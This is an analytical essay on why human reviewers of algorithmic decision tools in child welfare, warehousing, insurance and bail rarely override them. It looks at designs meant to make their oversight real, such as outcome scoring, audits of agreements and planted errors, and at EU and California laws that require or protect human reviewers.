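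When a fault in the tool made some scores wrong, Allegheny staff followed those scores less often than correct ones, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Kawakami and colleagues observed the sort of knowledge that could explain this. Staff sent someone to investigate a family with a low score because a caller's allegations about a relative visiting the child worried them. The tool had no record of the visit. No comparable test of the Amazon managers' overrides is public.

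Simple resistance to change should also fade as people get used to a system. The Allegheny staff thought they disagreed with the tool less than before. They attributed this partly to having become used to it and partly to having given up on being heard. A falling override rate, which a manager might take as growing acceptance, can therefore mean that staff have stopped passing on what they know.

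People can accept new tools that make more work for them. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) reports on a child-welfare agency whose teams discussed every case using a tool called 7ei. The study drew on 20 interviews, 15 planning meetings and 40 consultations about children's long-term placement. Eleven of the 20 interviewees said the tool added to an already heavy workload, but using it together under supervision helped caseworkers trust it. One case manager liked not having to make decisions alone. In Allegheny, by contrast, written objections mostly led to an explanation of why the score was right. The tools did different jobs, so the comparison suggests only that shared discussion may reduce refusal.

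### Who ends up in the sample

Interviews in a workplace miss people who have already left. All four supervisors in the Allegheny study had been in their posts for at least five years. Any who had resigned over the tool would have been missed, so the study may understate how strongly people objected. The county also chose to let the researchers in, and agencies with worse staff relations may be less willing to do so.

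To protect the people they interviewed, Kawakami and colleagues left out participants' identifying numbers for some sensitive quotations, including those about pressure to agree with the tool. This was sensible in a small office where colleagues might recognise one another, but readers can't tell whether two such remarks came from one person or two. The study is therefore good evidence that tracking overrides led some staff to act against their judgement, but a weak basis for estimating what share did.

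Leaked messages are skewed in the opposite direction, because managers who were satisfied with the staffing software had little reason to post in a channel set up to collect problems. Amazon's objection that only a few managers used the channel is fair, but it applies less to the company's own planning documents, which described overrides and loopholes as an obstacle to the whole project.

Surveys could supply the missing numbers, but vendors and consultants who sell AI products or advice have an interest in the answers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* cites a 2026 survey by Section, an AI consultancy, in which 40 percent of rank-and-file employees reported saving no time with AI. Someone who gets no benefit from a tool has an ordinary reason to stop using it, and a vendor's survey obscures that reason when it labels non-use "sabotage".

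The label "sabotage" can cover very different behaviour. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 employees, 250 have ignored a tool they found useless, 40 have refused an instruction they thought harmful, and 10 have deliberately fed the tool false data. A journalist could report that 30 percent of staff sabotage AI, although only 1 percent did anything most people would call sabotage. Employees who falsified data would also be the least likely to admit it, especially in a survey their employer arranged.

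## Review designs and legal protections that change the incentives

Employers who want reviewers to catch an AI system's errors can reduce the burden of overriding it or increase the risk of agreeing carelessly. Reviewers and managers can find ways around every design described here. Few employers have published controlled tests, so much of the evidence comes from sport, airport security and laboratory tasks. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require human reviewers, and in one case to protect them.

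### Scoring decisions against outcomes

An employer can grade reviewers on whether their decisions turned out to be right. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and a reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI doesn't measure either effect. In the illustrative model, grading on outcomes makes a right decision worth more to a reviewer, so the same penalty for overriding the AI deters her less often.

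Baseball umpires became more accurate under this kind of scoring, although they also learned from the data where they had gone wrong. Laboratory studies give employers little guidance on how large the reward for a right decision should be. Kaur and colleagues found that researchers usually set participants' base pay by rule of thumb and give no reason for the amount.

Outcome scores are also unreliable when reviewers handle few cases. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example got 94 and 90 decisions right out of 100. If each handled 100 new cases a month, B would do at least as well as A in nearly one month in five by luck alone. A manager would need about 370 cases from each reviewer to be reasonably sure the gap wasn't due to chance. In an office where each reviewer handles 15 serious reports a month, that would take about two years.

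Reviewers can raise their scores by taking the easy cases, so the employer has to assign cases at random. They can also raise their scores by avoiding only the mistakes that are likely to be discovered. A child-welfare screener who sends an investigator to every family will never miss a child in danger, and her score will look excellent unless somebody also counts the unnecessary investigations.

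### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Managers often examine only the overrides. British officials, for example, had to explain the recommendations they rejected but not the ones they accepted. This can make a good reviewer look worse than one who checks nothing. Reviewer A corrected six of the AI's ten errors, missed the other four and spoiled two correct outputs, while Reviewer B accepted everything. A manager who re-examines only the overrides will find two mistakes by A and none by B. If she re-examines a random quarter of all their cases instead, she will find on average 1.5 mistakes by A and 2.5 by B.

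Auditing decisions that agree with the AI also gives reviewers a reason to look at a case before accepting the output, though this effect weakens as the AI improves and errors become rare. Support for these audits comes mostly from economic models.

An auditor who can see that the AI and the reviewer agreed has little reason to reopen the file, and may fear the same penalties as the reviewer. The audit works better if the auditor decides the case from the original file without seeing either answer, but this takes as much work as deciding it again. The employer also needs to choose cases to audit at random, because staff who learn that auditors prefer high-value claims will take care with those and neglect the rest.

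### Paperwork for both answers

An employer can remove the extra work of disagreeing by requiring the same form whether a reviewer agrees or disagrees with the AI. In the illustrative model, this lowers a reviewer's threshold for overriding from 70 percent to 50 percent. It also makes checking more worthwhile, because correcting an error no longer takes extra work.

If the form takes ten minutes, completing it for all 100 cases would take almost 17 hours, compared with 80 minutes for Reviewer A's eight overrides. An employer could instead require it in a random fifth of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Or it could make the override form so short that it hardly discourages overrides. Kentucky judges, who had to give only a couple of words, overrode advice far more often than Polish counsellors, who had to type a justification. Judges also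 have far more independence than counsellors, so the paperwork explains only part of that gap.

Reviewers can defeat the form by pasting the same sentence into every acceptance, or by pasting the AI's explanation where there is one. A better form requires a detail that only someone who had opened the file could give, such as the date of the last home visit.

### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

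Employers can also have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion even if the reviewer later gives way. Suppose a screener's first answer differs from the AI's in 20 cases out of 100, the AI is right in 12 of those, and she switches to its answer every time. Her agreement rate is 100 percent, but she has given up eight correct answers. With the first answers on file, the employer can find those eight by re-examining only 20 cases. It will still miss errors that she and the AI both made.

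Benk and Miller's experiment showed that seeing an AI's recommendation changes how much evidence people require, so having reviewers answer before they see it also protects their own standard of evidence. But reviewers may then stick to their first answer, as Almog's freelancers did when an evaluator could see how often they changed it.

A reviewer can easily game this design in two ways. If the employer grades only final answers, she can enter anything first and then copy the AI. If the employer calculates the agreement rate from first answers, she will try to guess what the AI is about to recommend. Tennessee principals who knew a teacher's last growth score before watching her teach were in a good position to make this kind of guess. The first answer therefore best reflects the reviewer's own judgment when nobody grades it and the system actually hides the AI's output until she has entered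 it.

### Planted errors

Airports use threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener flags or misses it, a message explains that it was a test. The employer learns how many threats each screener catches, which it could almost never learn from real bags.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), they attributed this to a change in the volunteers' threshold for reporting a target instead of a loss of sensitivity.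 Short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

Signal detection theory predicts that screeners will catch a larger share of threats when planted test images make threats more common. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, a screener with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who wants only to minimise mistakes would set his threshold so high that he catches only about 10 percent of threats. If planted images raise the share to 6 in 100, his best threshold falls and he catches about 35 percent, but he also stops about 1 in 110 harmless bags instead of 1 in 2,000. Real screeners care more about a missed bomb than a needless search, so they catch far more threats than this, but frequent test images should move them in the same direction.

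Planting errors could also work for reviewers of AI outputs, as Yin and colleagues propose. An employer who does this must accept more false alarms in return for more catches, and must make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. A false sepsis alert on a real patient's chart could lead a nurse to take blood before anyone explained that it was a test. A child-welfare agency would do better to mix closed cases into the queue than to attach a false score to a real family.

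Reviewers can learn to recognise tests that use planted errors, particularly if the employer reuses a small set or the planted errors look cruder than natural ones. They may also warn each other. The tests cover only cases where the employer already knows the right answer, so they reveal little about how a reviewer uses information the employer lacks.

### Keeping override data out of discipline

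Removing the penalty is the most direct remedy. If nobody can use override counts in appraisals, pay or dismissal, reviewers will again override the system whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right, and the engineers who maintain it will get a more complete list of its suspected errors. American aviation has a partial precedent in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules generally escape a penalty for it, and NASA removes their names from the reports. The scheme covers people's own mistakes rather than disagreements with software, so it shows only that an industry can collect reports of errors without using them to punish people.

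A promise not to use override data may not be enough to stop reviewers from counting their own overrides. Allegheny staff worried about their override counts although nobody had set a limit, and umpires responded to marks that had little effect on their careers. An employer that wants to stop this should probably give the records to a separate team and show managers only totals for large groups. In an office of four supervisors, managers may be able to work out even from the total who overrode the system.

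Managers can evade a ban on using override counts by substituting another measure. Such a ban would not have covered length of stay or appeals, which managers tracked at naviHealth. It could also protect careless reviewers, so employers would still need a way to act on bad overrides that doesn't depend on counting them.

### Time to check

None of these remedies helps a reviewer who has no time to open the file. Gaube and colleagues list available time and resources among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. In the illustrative model, more time lowers the burden of effort, because a minute spent on one case no longer takes time from another. With an override penalty of 6, an inspection is worth 0.4. If a lighter caseload reduces its burden from 0.5 to 0.3, the reviewer resumes checking even though the penalty remains.

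The records from Cigna and the Polish job centres show how little time some reviewers get, but neither organisation tested how changing that time affects errors. More time might not help much, since Almog's freelancers were no more accurate when they spent slightly longer on their first answers.

An employer could lower the quota and check a sample of files for signs of real work, such as a call to the family or a corrected record. Software could instead enforce a minimum time for each case, but reviewers could meet it by leaving a file open while they worked on something else. If the AI's confidence is reliable, staff can also skip routine cases. A reviewer with ten hours for 100 cases has six minutes for each, but if she can safely skip 70 of them, she has 20 minutes for each of the other 30.

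### When no right answer arrives

Scoring and auditing both need someone to establish who was right. That is often impossible in child protection, parole and much of social work.

An agency can often check the reasons for an override. If an Allegheny supervisor overrides a score because the father is in jail, a colleague can confirm this the same day. A reviewer whose facts keep turning out to be true deserves some trust, although she may still weigh them badly.

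The agency can also ask a second person to decide the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is wrong in 41 percent of the cases where one reviewer contradicts it and in 74 percent of the cases where two independent reviewers do. The second review helps less if both reviewers read the same misleading note in the file, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

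Agencies should not pay or grade reviewers for matching each other, because that would give reviewers, like content moderators, a reason to predict their colleagues' answers. Comparing reviewers' answers is safer as a test of the AI system than as a test of the staff.

### Bias and error in overrides

An employer may reasonably fear that reviewers who face no penalty will bring back the prejudice and inconsistency the system was meant to reduce. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Kentucky judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. A rule that protected every override would also protect overrides like these.

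A court can detect this kind of bias from patterns across many cases, without penalising each override. Suppose a tool recommends release for 500 white and 500 Black defendants with the same scores, and a judge overrides it for 45 of the white defendants and 75 of the Black ones. No single override proves bias, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. The court can then ask the judge to explain the pattern. She may have a good reason, such as differences in the charges, which the court can check.

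Employers can also penalise only overrides that prove wrong, as the threshold model recommends, or only those made in bad faith. Where neither is possible, they can send disagreements to a third person who sees both answers without knowing which came from the AI. That person has less reason to favour the software out of fear or a colleague out of loyalty.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which the European Parliament adopted in 2024, explicitly protects some reviewers. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as Uber and Deliveroo, as well as platforms for cleaning, care work and translation. Article 10 requires these platforms to employ enough people to oversee the decisions that automated systems take or support. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. They must also receive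 "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

The protection does not depend on the overseer being right. Read literally, it would cover a mistaken override made in the course of her duties, so she would face no penalty for disagreeing. The text leaves unclear whether "other adverse treatment" includes a lost bonus, a target for agreement or an uncomfortable monthly meeting. Most of the workers described so far faced penalties of these kinds, so the strength of the protection will depend heavily on how national courts read the phrase.

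Overseers may also have trouble proving why they were dismissed. Under Article 23, drivers and riders who present facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights can require the platform to prove another reason. The article covers people who perform platform work, which may not include an overseer in the company's office. If her manager dismissed her, citing slowness, after she had overridden 20 account suspensions, she might have to prove that the overrides were the real reason.

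Other articles require a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. These requests can give the overseer information that the software lacked, such as a driver's explanation that he cancelled three trips because his car had broken down.

A directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, and generally gives people no claim against a private company until their own country has passed such a law. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that all but four states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of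 the directive. Coverage of the new laws has concentrated on whether drivers count as employees, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence that a country protects overseers well.

Germany had published no draft law to implement the EU Platform Work Directive by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). It was one of eight states without a draft in late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late states to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a separate directive on whistle-blowers. The Czech government has published a draft and expects its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union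 Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech changes will weaken labour protection in other industries, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers far more workplaces but gives the reviewer less. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. *Article 14 Human oversight* lists what overseers must be able to do, including interpret the output, override it, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias.

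Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). It also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources and activities. Neither article mentions dismissal or discipline.

An insurer could give its reviewers full power to override an AI system and still set them a target of 95 percent agreement with it. For protection, the reviewers would have to rely on the argument that the target deprives them of real authority or the necessary support. The Platform Work Directive states such protection explicitly.

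The EU AI Act addresses automation bias but not reviewers who keep quiet to protect themselves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the duty to enable awareness of this bias falls on the companies that build the systems, although workplace design also causes it. Levitina (2024) argues more broadly in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the Act and the EU's data protection law neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in an organisation's governance.

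These duties do not yet apply. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the two oversight articles without otherwise changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, credit and policing, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

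The Act covers systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A private company could therefore keep an older hiring tool outside the oversight rules by not changing its design significantly.

### California's SB 947

California's narrower No Robo Bosses Act, passed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the output. It may not use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

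This nominally gives the reviewer a veto. The statute forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, complain to the state's Labor Commissioner or help to enforce it, but it does not mention the reviewer. A reviewer who reported her employer for dismissing somebody on a score she had rejected would be covered. If the employer replaced her because she rejected too many scores, she would have to persuade a court that rejecting them had helped to enforce the law.

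The final text also requires less of the reviewer than the June 2026 version of the bill, which would have required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The reviewer can now corroborate an output with the data that produced it. For example, if software flags a warehouse worker for 80 minutes of idle scanner time, the reviewer can confirm the result by finding 80 idle minutes in the log. If the scanner's battery had failed, the log would not show it, and the law does not require the reviewer to ask the worker what happened.

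The duty applies only when employers rely "primarily" on the system, which gives them another way around it. A manager could add a short note of his own and argue that the software was one factor among several. The statute makes this harder by requiring the employer to prove that claim once someone has shown that the employer used a system in the decision.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 for each violation. Earlier versions let workers sue for damages, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but the legislature removed that right. A union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

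### Clinicians

SB 947 does little for nurses and doctors who override clinical software, because it concerns discipline rather than patient care, though it might help them indirectly. If a California hospital's software scored nurses on how often they followed alerts, and the hospital wanted to discipline them mainly on that score, a person would have to corroborate the score first. The law would not restrain a manager who read the alert log himself and drew his own conclusions.

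California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny insured care as medically unnecessary. Like the EU's AI Act, it requires a human reviewer but does not protect that person from the employer's targets. UnitedHealth says physicians already make every naviHealth denial. The dispute there concerns pressure on the staff who refer cases to those physicians.

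The American nurses' union wants a ban on retaliation against nurses who override software. Even that ban would remove only part of the burden that Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse, described, because she would still need to find a doctor to approve the override.

| Law | Requires a human reviewer | Protects the reviewer who overrides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Yes, on work platforms | Yes, from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | Four states met the deadline |
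| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 947 | Yes, when discipline rests mainly on software | Not by name | Applies from July 2027 |
| Physicians Make Decisions Act | Yes, for denials of insured care | No | In force |

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then make flawed tools seem acceptable, because an agency can say that a person is in charge, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails.

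Green proposes institutional oversight, in which agencies must justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the same approach for the AI Act, arguing that policy should allow for people's tendency to take shortcuts.

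SB 947 shows how human review could become a formality. Every worker dismissed mainly on the basis of software output must receive a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The notice will read the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the case or a minute checking the log against itself. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) connects the law to "quasi-automation", a term the researcher Ben Wagner proposed in 2019 for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. Rules for fully automated decisions then no longer apply, although the person has changed almost nothing.

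One reply is that reviewers can sometimes judge a system's output well. Allegheny staff followed miscalculated scores less often than correct ones, and the child-protection teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills made better use of a risk score than the algorithm would have made alone. When reviewers fail because a manager penalises overrides or allows them a second per case, their failure is little evidence of what people are capable of. A rule like Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive addresses such causes directly. But this reply defends only laws that protect the reviewer, and most of the laws in the table don't.

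Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as one layer of a larger safety system and say it cannot deal with every risk. They want someone to check individual outputs, others to monitor the AI system's performance over weeks and retrain or redesign it, and compliance staff to enforce the rules. They share some of Green's worry and warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

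Green's alternative also has an incentive problem, because the agency that wants the tool would write the justification for it. Advance approval also cannot catch faults that appear later, such as Allegheny's miscalculated scores. But the two approaches can work together. A public body deciding whether to approve a tool could require the agency to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught, how long they had for each case, and what happened to those who disagreed with the tool.
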